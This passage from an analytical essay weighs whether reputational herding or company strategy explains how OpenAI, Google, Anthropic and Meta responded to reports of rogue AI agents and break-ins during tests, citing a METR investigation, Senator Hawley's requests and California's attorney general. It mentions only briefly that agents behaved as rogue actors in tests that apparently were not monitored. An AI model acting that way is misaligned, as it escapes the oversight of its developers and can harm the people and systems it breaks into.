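Most of what the four companies did makes sense as company strategy. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation would harm the companies, so OpenAI had reason to call the problem industry-wide, and Google had reason to say nothing, even if no executive feared for their job. Three of the four chief executives also helped to found their companies, and founders usually have less to fear from a board than hired managers do. Altman is a partial exception, because OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023 and reinstated him within days. Sundar Pichai of Google is the only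 hired manager among the four, and his company was the slowest to admit its break-ins, but four companies are far too few to show whether the two facts are connected.

The clearest signs of career concerns come from lower-ranking employees who resigned, lost their jobs or said their colleagues were afraid to speak. These employees worried about being punished for objecting to risks, whereas the theory of reputational herding is about the managers who accept those risks.

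To learn whether concern for their own reputations influenced the leaders, we would need to know what they said when they decided how to run the tests, including whether anyone at OpenAI proposed monitoring the tests and was told that other developers didn't. We would also need to know whether the directors compared OpenAI's failure with Anthropic's when they next considered Altman's pay. METR's investigation could not settle this because it mainly covered one week of the agents' behaviour and did not establish when OpenAI learned of it.

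Hawley asked OpenAI for records of its policies and of how it had handled rogue AI. California's attorney general had already demanded documents, and complains that OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the government lawsuit against OpenAI goes ahead, it could reveal executives' private messages, as Waymo's lawsuit against Uber did. Anthropic, Meta and Google face no comparable government lawsuit, so any internal evidence about motive is likely to come from OpenAI, whose failure was least like the others'.
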